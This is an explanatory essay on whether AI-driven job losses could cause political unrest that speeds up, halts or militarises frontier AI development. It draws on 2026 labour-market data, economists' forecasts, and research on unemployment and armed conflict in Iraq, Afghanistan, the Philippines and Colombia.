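# Could job loss caused by AI lead to political instability that changes how AI is developed?

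## What is the argument, step by step?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of the work of programmers, translators and customer-service staff, and the companies that build it expect it to do far more. Economists usually study how such a change affects wages and employment. There is also a political question of whether sudden job losses from AI could destabilise governments, and whether those governments would respond by changing how AI develops. The question concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources.

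The argument that this could happen has four links:

1. AI displaces many workers within a short time.
2. The displaced workers cause unrest.
3. The unrest threatens those in power.
4. Their response changes frontier AI.

### From lost jobs to a threatened government

The argument starts with a labour shock, which is a sudden loss of jobs or pay across a place, trade or country from a cause outside the workers' control. Suddenness matters because economies have usually absorbed new machines over time. When a machine does nine-tenths of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, provided customers want ten times the output. This rebound is called Jevons' paradox. Once machines do nearly everything in a trade, as on modern farms, workers move to other trades.

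In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recounts this history but doesn't expect it to repeat. The January 2026 essay defends his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though it accepts that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. He argues that AI is improving faster than earlier machines did, and over a much wider range of mental work, so a junior analyst who loses a job in finance may find that jobs in law and consulting are disappearing at the same time. Amodei has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company sells AI. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported him making the more hopeful case for new work, alongside Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. But Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than past technologies, and that an economy under unusual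 strain may not adjust in the usual way. Link one depends on that caveat, because the same job losses spread over forty years would not be a shock in the sense used here.

In February, Euronews (2026) described one of the more pessimistic scenarios, a thought experiment in which the United States is in recession by mid-2027 and unemployment is above 10% in 2028. Those dates are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

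In the second link, unrest means collective protest, strikes, riots or sabotage, short of organised armed conflict. Armed conflict is organised fighting between a state and an armed group, or between armed groups. Researchers often set a high threshold for its gravest form, civil war. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) counted a conflict as a civil war only if combat killed at least 1,000 people a year and each side suffered at least 5% of the deaths. The difference between unrest and armed conflict is a recurring problem in this subject, because people who worry about AI mostly have unrest in mind, at least at first, while much of the theory they use comes from the study of rebels and civil wars.

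The third link is political instability, meaning a serious threat to a government's hold on power or to the rules by which power changes hands. Much unrest never becomes that serious. An ordinary election defeat doesn't count either, because it follows the rules, although fear of defeat may influence a government as much as protests do. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* draws a comparison with the 1930s, when fascism rose amid mass unemployment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) goes further and describes a possible breakdown of the American state after AI displaces its educated elites. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is concerned with slower damage. He expects inequality greater than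 any seen so far without competition policy and changes to political institutions.

### Opportunity cost and grievance

Why would losing a job make anyone riot? Two mechanisms compete to explain it.

Opportunity cost is what a person gives up by fighting or rioting, chiefly the wages of lawful work. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, and Herschel Grossman extended it to rebellion in 1991. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, set it out in a compact form. Each potential rebel has a threshold wage, *w\**, above which he would rather work than fight. The threshold differs from person to person with commitment to the cause, fear of risk and feelings about violence. Let *N* be the number of potential rebels, *w* the going wage, and *F*(*w*) the share of them whose threshold lies at or below that wage. Those people work. The rest fight,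 and their number is

*N*(1 − *F*(*w*)).

As *w* falls, so does *F*(*w*), and the number of fighters rises. In an invented example, 99% of 10,000 potential rebels prefer work at $20 an hour, and 97% still prefer it at $12. The pay cut triples the rebel force from 100 to 300, though almost everyone stays at work. Applying the model to unemployment requires one more assumption, that unemployment rises because employers want less labour, which also pushes wages down. Job loss caused by AI would fit that assumption well.

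Collier and Hoeffler know that non-economists find such reasoning fanciful, so they give an example from the Russian civil war. Four million men deserted from the Red and White armies, and the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. The recruits were peasants, who had more to lose by staying in the ranks at harvest time.

The model depends on assumptions that its users seldom state. Berman and colleagues list three: rebellion is a full-time occupation, it takes little skill, and a shortage of recruits limits rebel groups. The first fits guerrilla groups much better than riots, because an employed person can join a riot for an evening after work. A weaker version of the model still applies to riots, because an arrest can ruin someone's future career. Young people who expect AI to leave them without a career would therefore have less to fear from a criminal record.

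Grievance is a sense of unjust loss for which someone can be blamed. People with a grievance may take to the streets, or they may shelter, fund and excuse those who act, and withhold information from the police. Falling wages or employment should therefore increase violence through grievance too, so a correlation between unemployment and violence is not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. Collier and Hoeffler concede that their own data have this problem, since low income may mean that recruits can be hired for little pay or that people are angry about being poor.

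The two explanations make different predictions. If opportunity cost drives unrest, the reason for the lost wage is irrelevant, so a drought should cause as much unrest as a robot, and new jobs at the old pay should end it. If grievance drives unrest, it matters a great deal who is to blame and whether the loss seems fair. Workers who see their employer's profits rise as the software arrives have someone to blame, and people who still have jobs may join them out of sympathy or fear. Replacing the lost pay with a cheque might not end the unrest, because a job brings standing as well as income. Christopher Cramer's background paper for the World Bank, *Unemployment and Participation in Violence* (2010), draws on the economist Robert Solow's point that labour is unlike other commodities because norms of fairness and ideas of status govern how it is bought and sold.

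Neither mechanism works automatically. Poverty can reduce insurgent violence, for instance because informants sell information to the government for less, or because there is less wealth worth seizing. Grievance may also lead people to withdraw from politics. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, a study of European, British and American opinion, found that the belief that AI replaces workers was associated with lower trust in democracy but also with less willingness to engage politically over the technology. The two mechanisms are also not always easy to separate, since a dismissed worker can have both a grievance and more free time. *Why do civil wars occur?* (2011), a review of the theory, objects that some motives do not belong clearly to either mechanism.

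### Why young men are at the centre

Young men matter to this argument mainly because of opportunity cost, the income a recruit gives up by fighting. Rebel groups recruit from young men, so Collier and Hoeffler used male secondary schooling as one of their measures of that income. The economist Jack Hirshleifer inferred that the poor have a comparative advantage in violence because they give up little by fighting. Writers on population added the "youth bulge", an unusually large share of young people in a country, and argued that having many young men with little lawful work makes a country prone to war. After reviewing this literature, Cramer found no empirical grounds for the widespread belief in a strong, automatic link from unemployment to violence, and he pointed out that reliable figures on youth unemployment barely existed for any developing country.

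The account needs some adjustment to apply to AI, because Amodei's forecast concerns entry-level office jobs, which young women take as well as young men. A commentator in UnHerd makes the link to men by recalling that young men became especially angry after the 2008 recession, and asks what an era of insecure white-collar work would bring.

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles of political instability, emphasises education rather than the sex and age emphasised in the usual account. He argues that popular misery leads to revolution only when it is organised by "counter-elites", ambitious and educated people whom the existing order has no room for. He worries most about law graduates. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. When a reader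 objected that America lacks a large enough cohort of angry youth, Turchin agreed that its youth bulge had peaked in the late 2010s, but he did not consider the bulge the most important cause of instability. If he is right, counting idle young men would miss the danger. On his theory, a few thousand capable organisers could matter more than a million people out of work, although they would still need a discontented public to lead.

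### What the response could do to frontier AI

A government under threat could change frontier AI development in three ways. It could speed development up, if ministers want economic growth to pay for relief or believe that more capable systems will help them restore order. It could slow or halt development, for example through a moratorium that legally suspends data centre construction for a fixed or open-ended period. Or it could militarise development, by putting it under military or security direction or by turning it mainly to military or security uses.

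Two of these can happen together. A crash programme under a defence ministry would make AI development both faster and militarised. If a government banned companies from training larger models while its security agencies continued to do so in secret, development would be slower overall and militarised.

AI development and deployment are often confused. Development is building more capable models, while deployment is putting existing models to use, including to replace workers. People who have lost their jobs to AI have a grievance about deployment, and the obvious remedies apply to it, such as a rule that a human must handle insurance claims or a tax on automated call centres. Such measures could save many jobs without cancelling any training runs. They would still affect development indirectly if they cut the revenue that persuades investors to pay for the next model. A moratorium on data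 centres would affect both directly, because companies need data centres to train models and to run them.

Demands for control of AI may also leave out job loss. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed giving government the power to block the deployment of dangerous models, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. For job loss, he instead suggests wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support.

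Writers disagree about whether any government could stop AI development. Amodei's January essay calls the idea untenable, because other companies would continue and authoritarian states would not agree to stop. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues instead that a non-violent movement could handicap the industry by winning over the public, the media, politicians or investors. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, come closest to defending the whole argument, since they want campaigners to turn unrest over automation into a ban on frontier research.

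### Why multiplying the links can mislead

A chain of four uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. As an illustration only, give each link a 50% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones have held. The chance of the whole chain is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the answer is very sensitive to them: at 70% a link the total is 24%, and at 30% it is below 1%. The sum is a useful check on any story whose every step sounds plausible, but it can go wrong in both directions.

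One reason is that the links are not independent, because a common cause such as the speed of displacement can affect all of them. People tend to estimate each link in isolation, forgetting to assume that the earlier ones held. Suppose that displacement is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each link on its own then has a 50% chance. The whole chain has a 41% chance in the fast case and almost none in the slow one, which averages to about 21%. That is more than three times the 6% we get by multiplying four separate 50% chances.

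The steps in the argument also affect each other, which can make the conclusion less likely. AI capable enough to displace half of all junior office workers might also bring the 10–20% annual growth that Amodei thinks possible, and a government could use the new revenue to reduce a good deal of the anger. Displaced workers would also have less leverage. Amodei worries that democracy depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, and people whom software has already replaced can't put pressure on their employer by going on strike.

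The other reason is that 6% is the chance of reaching this outcome by one route, and there are others. Governments may militarise frontier AI out of rivalry with each other, whatever happens to jobs. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington amid fears for jobs, but the chapters that follow turn to Chinese espionage and national security. If events went that way, the outcome would look like link four, but links one to three would have done little to cause it.

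Fear of job loss may also cause a backlash (organised public or political opposition to AI, lawful or not) before the jobs are lost. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) found that Americans and Canadians who expected AI to replace workers already favoured taxes and controls on it in November 2023. Politicians can act on such expectations too, as Leicht anticipated in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025. Amodei came to see public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. Frontier AI could therefore meet serious political resistance while unemployment is still low, and the resistance could fade if the feared losses never come.

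## How many jobs has AI displaced so far, and whose?

American unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to official figures cited in Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Those figures do not look like a labour shock. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Government statisticians also lowered their earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

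### How unemployment can fall while hiring is weak

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. People without work generally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. In a town where 95 people work and five are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5%. If one of the five stops looking, the rate falls to about 4%, even though nobody has found a job.

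The national labour force also shrank, by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, so the number in work hardly changed. Many of those who left the labour force had not lost hope of finding work. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Carbonaro that the country needs fewer new jobs to maintain full employment because its workforce is ageing and immigration is lower.

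People who already have jobs are mostly keeping them. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of payrolls, and that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. But hiring is slow, which makes this a bad time to look for a first job.

The weakness is greatest in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an analysis by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic growth path. That estimate assumes the growth of 2005–19 would have continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or only about 2% in more than three years, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers blame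 a lack of hiring, and warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million gap.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Employers attribute few layoffs to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find work, records the reasons companies give for announced job cuts. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* reports that companies cited AI for 121,401 cuts from January to October 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts, but for only 1,265 in October. At September's rate, American employers lay off 16 million people in ten months, so the cuts attributed to AI are less than 1% of layoffs.

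Workers' own accounts suggest a much larger number. In the summer of 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Three per cent of the roughly 165 million employed Americans would be about five million people. That is about 24 times the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

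Neither figure is a good measure of displacement. The 3% represents fewer than forty respondents, and workers often can't know why an employer cut their job. Employers may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. Some of the cuts may be temporary. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying people off for AI, and that it expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs. Forrester expects employers to refill those jobs offshore or at much lower pay, which would still be a loss for the original workers.

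### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to their less-exposed peers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for events that affected a whole company, so a firm that stopped all hiring wouldn't produce the result.

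The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which updates the data, found no widespread displacement across the economy. By June 2026, however, employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below what it would have been if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed workers their age. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

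The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to less-exposed ones, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers. If the less-exposed group grows to 110 and the exposed group shrinks to 89, the gap is 19%, but the exposed group has lost only 11 jobs. The earlier 16% figure isn't directly comparable, because it controls for company-wide events and the 19% doesn't. On a consistent measure, the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作* (冷眸, 2026).

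It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. But it narrows when they control for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

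Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment instead, using the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant rise. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

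Both sets of results could be right. If a graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 now manages a restaurant instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The graduate would lose pay and status, but much less than if they were unemployed. The household survey may also include too few recent graduates to detect a modest effect.

International data suggest another explanation for the declining share of juniors. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They studied the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI, because a distant head office's decision to adopt AI is less likely to be a response to local hiring conditions. Juniors became a smaller share of staff at these affiliates than at comparable ones, mainly because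 the affiliates employed more senior people. For example, if an office with 20 juniors and 80 seniors hires 20 more seniors, its junior share falls from 20% to about 17%, even though it still has 20 juniors.

Studies also disagree about AI's effect on pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment across 321 occupations but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed ones after 2023. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. Edlich and Slok's averages cover workers of all ages, so they could easily hide a fall in hiring among the youngest. They also found that low earners suffered most, but low-paid Americans had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway.

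Economists still disagree about how much AI has affected employment. Fairlie and Wu cite four studies, including the payroll study, that found sizeable declines in exposed occupations, and four that found limited effects or other explanations. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). There is fairly good evidence that young people have found fewer openings in some occupations since 2022, weaker evidence on how much of that AI caused, and almost no evidence that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

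### Forecasts of larger losses

In their outlook for 2027, Goldman Sachs's economists write that the layoff wave people feared at the start of 2026 never arrived. They expect another year of little hiring and little firing before AI starts to cause larger job losses. They expect a recession to set off the layoffs, but they do not forecast one in 2027.

Companies seem to put off replacing people with machines until falling sales force them to cut costs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October note in which Goldman's Joseph Briggs made this case. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover.

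Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people over a decade. 赵 explains in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* that this estimate is based on past data, in which each 1% gain in productivity from technology pushed a further 0.5–0.6% of workers out of their jobs. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15%, and 15 × 0.6 = 9. In the same data, unemployment rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points for each 1% gain, then returned to normal after about two years.

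These ratios show why the speed of the gain matters so much to the argument. If the whole 15% gain arrived at once, they would imply a rise in unemployment of 4.5 to 6 percentage points, to around 9% or 10%. If the gain were spread evenly over ten years, and each year's effect faded after two years, unemployment would rise by about one point at most. These estimates are crude, because nobody knows whether Goldman's ratios hold for a change as large as 15%.

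The main forecasts differ in what they count as well as in how much they expect.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the United States | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 | Lichtenberg |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | AI displaces up to 9% of workers | Over about a decade | Lichtenberg |
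| McKinsey Global Institute | 6–16 million workers may need to change occupation | 2035 | Lichtenberg |
| Congressional Budget Office | Unemployment of 4.5% | 2027 | Carbonaro |
| Philadelphia Fed's survey of forecasters | Unemployment averages 4.3% | 2027 | Carbonaro |

A displaced worker who finds a new job within two months counts in full towards Goldman's 9% but hardly affects the unemployment rate. Fifteen million people displaced over ten years is 1.5 million a year. The government counted 7.4 million workers who lost jobs involuntarily from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.5 million a year from all causes, so AI would add about 60% to the normal rate. That would be painful but far less severe than Amodei's forecast. If half of those losses came in a two-year recession, AI would more than double the normal rate, on top of the recession's own layoffs. It would then be hard to tell whether any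 unrest was about AI or the recession.

Amodei's forecast has until May 2030 to come true, and unemployment has fallen since he made it. Sceptics see that as a sign that he has misjudged how employers behave. The labour economist Guy Berger takes a middle position in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment as bad as in 2009–13 but lasting longer. He does expect rapid and unpleasant changes in individual occupations, at different times over years or decades. If he is right, governments would face discontent in one occupation after another, and rarely in all of them at once.

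AI has so far reduced employment mostly through slower hiring, but earlier technology suggests this may not last. Goldman examined 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit hard, including typists, bookkeepers and travel agents. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, mostly because more people left or lost their jobs and less because hiring slowed. Either AI works differently from earlier technology or most of its effect hasn't arrived. Only 23% of American workplaces had made AI part of any regular work process by October.

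### Who is exposed

Young people have more trouble getting hired, but older workers have a harder time after losing a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports findings by Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one. The extra time needed to return to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. These are early results from a survey that leaves out anyone who never got a first job.

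Graduates are more exposed to AI because it does the kind of work they do. Goldman sees the clearest damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.6% in early 2026 (文婷, 2026, *斯坦福新研究：AI尚未冲击就业，但应届生得注意了*). But graduates also recover better from losing a job. In earlier waves of technological change, younger, college-educated and urban workers who were displaced lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other displaced workers.

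The evidence on differences by sex is less direct. Women do most clerical work in the United States and men do most programming, so AI threatens jobs held by both. National unemployment figures can't show which sex AI has hurt more, because a rise in unemployment among young men could as easily come from a slump in homebuilding as from AI.

Most conflict studies concern young, poor men with little schooling. The Americans most exposed to AI so far are also young, but they usually have more education and better alternatives. They look much more like the frustrated graduates in Turchin's theory than the recruits in Collier and Hoeffler's. Manual workers may have gained from AI for now. Goldman found that hiring for AI-related construction had largely made up for the slower job growth in the most exposed industries. Data centre construction employs electricians and labourers, many of them young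 men without degrees.

When jobs disappear through slow hiring rather than mass layoffs, the people affected have fewer ways to find each other and act together. A factory closure leaves hundreds of people in one town with the same grievance on the same day, and a company to blame. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications may never learn whether AI had anything to do with it, and has no former colleagues to organise with. Such people may still be angry, and 53% of Americans told a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they worry AI will put someone in their household out of work.

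### Jobs at risk far from where companies build AI

The Philippines may have the most at stake. Its outsourcing industry, which handles calls and paperwork for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people and earned US$40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). India has the world's other very large outsourcing industry, and CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that AI has begun to take over tasks in both countries.

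If AI is displacing workers, call centres should be among the first places to show it, because software can now hold a conversation with a customer. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In poorer countries, call-centre work has been one of the most reliable routes into a formal office job.

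Yet the Philippine industry is still growing. Its contact centres alone employ 1.68 million people, according to a trade association figure cited in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) found that American companies have kept hiring cheap labour abroad. Employers may be cutting call-centre jobs in some countries while moving other jobs to cheaper countries, which would reconcile these figures. That could protect Filipino workers for a few years and leave them more exposed afterwards. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's job growth is already slowing, even as its revenue rises.

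If AI job losses caused severe political instability in the Philippines, frontier AI development could still be almost unaffected. The Philippine government could restrict local firms' use of AI, but it has no authority over the mostly American companies that build frontier models, or over the foreign clients who decide whether to replace a call centre with software. A local ban might even speed up the losses by making Filipino workers more expensive compared with software.

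The Philippines is also one of the countries where Berman and colleagues tested whether unemployment increases insurgency. Even there, call centre workers, who are English-speaking city dwellers and many of them women, differ from the rural poor among whom insurgents have mainly recruited.

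## Does unemployment draw young men into armed conflict?

In December 2006, a senior American general in Iraq argued at a press briefing that young men with jobs were less likely to join the insurgency. According to Berman and colleagues, the vast majority of aid money meant to reduce political violence is based on the same idea. Their threshold-wage model, in which men choose between work and rebellion, predicts that attacks increase when unemployment does. They tested this prediction on insurgencies in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found that attacks fell when unemployment rose.

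### Unemployment and attacks in three insurgencies

Berman and colleagues matched labour surveys with military records of attacks on government and allied forces. They used three surveys of 104 Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2007, surveys of 363 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009, and figures for 78 Philippine provinces in eight years between 1997 and 2006.

Comparing different districts could easily mislead, because a remote district with a long history of rebellion may also have few jobs. The study therefore compared each district with itself over time, after subtracting nationwide changes. In Afghanistan, districts with higher unemployment had more attacks than other districts, but when unemployment rose within a district, attacks there tended to fall.

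In Iraq, one extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with an estimated 3% fewer attacks, or roughly 151 instead of 155 per quarter in a district of 600,000 people. In Afghanistan, the decline was about 1%. The Iraqi and Afghan results are weak evidence on their own, but the Philippine result is much stronger. If unemployment had no relationship with attacks in any of the three countries, combined results this strong would occur only about 0.4% of the time, or about 2% if errors in the three estimates were correlated in the least favourable way.

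The result is more surprising because fighting destroys jobs by scaring off investors and closing markets, which alone should make unemployment and violence rise together. Attacks that killed civilians had no significant relationship with unemployment.

Berman and colleagues offer several explanations. Poorer towns have less worth seizing. Checkpoints, curfews and blast walls keep out attackers, but they also keep out lorries and commuters, which reduces employment. Informants may also be cheaper where people are poor. In colonial Malaya, the British paid them according to the rank of the insurgent they betrayed.

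To test the last two explanations, Berman and colleagues looked at the share of insurgent attacks on troops that killed no civilians, which was about 92% in Iraq. Insurgents usually try to spare civilians, who might otherwise inform on them. But if checkpoints or informants make it harder to operate, insurgents may have to use cruder methods, such as bombs triggered by a sensor rather than by a hidden watcher. The share should then fall when unemployment is high, especially in crowded places.

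The data fit this prediction. In an Iraqi district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, one extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a fall of almost three percentage points in that share. The Philippine data show a similar pattern. This evidence can't separate the effect of checkpoints from that of informants, and it doesn't rule out the lure of richer towns. But it counts against grievance as the main force, because angry unemployed people should have told the army less, making precise attacks easier.

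The study's main weakness is that nobody knows why unemployment changed. The model concerns job losses caused by employers needing fewer workers, but unemployment could have risen for other reasons. A new checkpoint, for example, may reduce both employment and attacks. Berman and colleagues accept that unemployment might still cause some extra violence, which other forces outweigh. They also warn that their results don't mean job creation causes violence. The size of the effect is uncertain too. An earlier version of the study, which covered only Iraq and the Philippines, estimated that attacks in Iraq fell by 5.4% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment.

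Attacks also stop where insurgents have already won, since there are no soldiers left to attack. High unemployment could therefore coincide with fewer recorded attacks if it helped insurgents win territory. Berman and colleagues doubt that this explains their Afghan result, because it should have produced a cluster of unusually quiet districts, and there is no such cluster in the data.

Unemployed people may also be less inclined to fight. *Employment Status and Support for Wartime Violence* (Shaver, 2016) uses a large wartime survey to compare unemployed Iraqis with other citizens. The unemployed were less optimistic, had less faith in their ability to change anything, and were much less likely to support violence against Coalition forces. Shaver draws on psychological research in which people who lose their jobs tend to become depressed, anxious and helpless rather than angry.

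A man's opinion in a survey may not show whether he would fight, and an unemployed man hoping for a Coalition-funded job had good reason to give a mild answer. An insurgency also needs only a small minority, which averages may hide. Still, Shaver's finding is evidence against the assumption that losing a job makes people furious, and it would apply to office workers as much as to labourers.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

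The best evidence on the other side comes from a natural experiment, a study that separates cause from correlation by using a change outside people's control. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) used changes in world prices, including a 68% fall in the price of coffee between 1997 and 2003. It relied on price changes that began with supply in other countries, so neither guerrillas nor checkpoints in Colombia could have caused them.

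Colombia had been at war since the 1960s, when communist guerrillas took up arms against the government. Right-wing paramilitaries later joined the fighting. Dube and Vargas followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 to see whether violence changed more in those that grew more coffee. The fall in coffee prices led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths in the average coffee municipality, relative to municipalities that grew none.

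Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, as they would have to if the opportunity-cost explanation were right. Both sides recruited rural workers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum. Guerrillas who received no salary still got food and clothes, which former fighters described as a reason to join in hard times.

Dube and Vargas tested other explanations. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas, which is evidence against the idea that farmers switched from coffee to coca, the raw material for cocaine, and brought the violence of the drug trade with them. The government had not withdrawn from these areas either. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because their 2008 draft found that the same fall in prices led to only 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks.

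Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by an extra 14%. Higher prices brought local governments more tax revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. Armed groups drilled so many holes in the main pipeline to take oil that it became known as "the flute". The mayors of six oil towns also gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

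### Why coffee and oil act in opposite directions

Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher coffee price raises the demand for labour and the wage that a man gives up by fighting. Producing oil takes expensive equipment and few workers, so a higher oil price increases the wealth worth stealing but has little effect on wages.

The economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó put this into a model, which Dube and Vargas adapted. In simplified form, *F* fighters steal a share *S* of the economy's total income *Y*, which consists of wages and the returns on capital. Each fighter gets an equal part of the loot. A worker earns the wage *w* but loses the share *S* to theft. People move between the two occupations until they pay the same:

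*S* × *Y* / *F* = (1 − *S*) × *w*.

Suppose 800 workers earn $10 a day each and capital earns $10,000 a day, for a total of $18,000. If 200 fighters steal a tenth of it, they get $9 each. Workers keep nine-tenths of their wages, which is also $9, so nobody has a reason to switch between working and fighting.

Now suppose that coffee prices collapse and wages halve. Total income falls to $14,000. Fighters get $7 each, less than before, but workers keep only $4.50, so some of them take up arms. If instead an oil boom doubles the income from capital and leaves wages unchanged, total income rises to $28,000. Each fighter then gets $14 while workers still keep $9, so fighting again becomes more attractive. Fighting can therefore pay better than work whether the country has become poorer or richer.

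Dube and Vargas also found the Colombian pattern in commodities other than coffee and oil. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence, while higher prices for coal and gold were associated with more.

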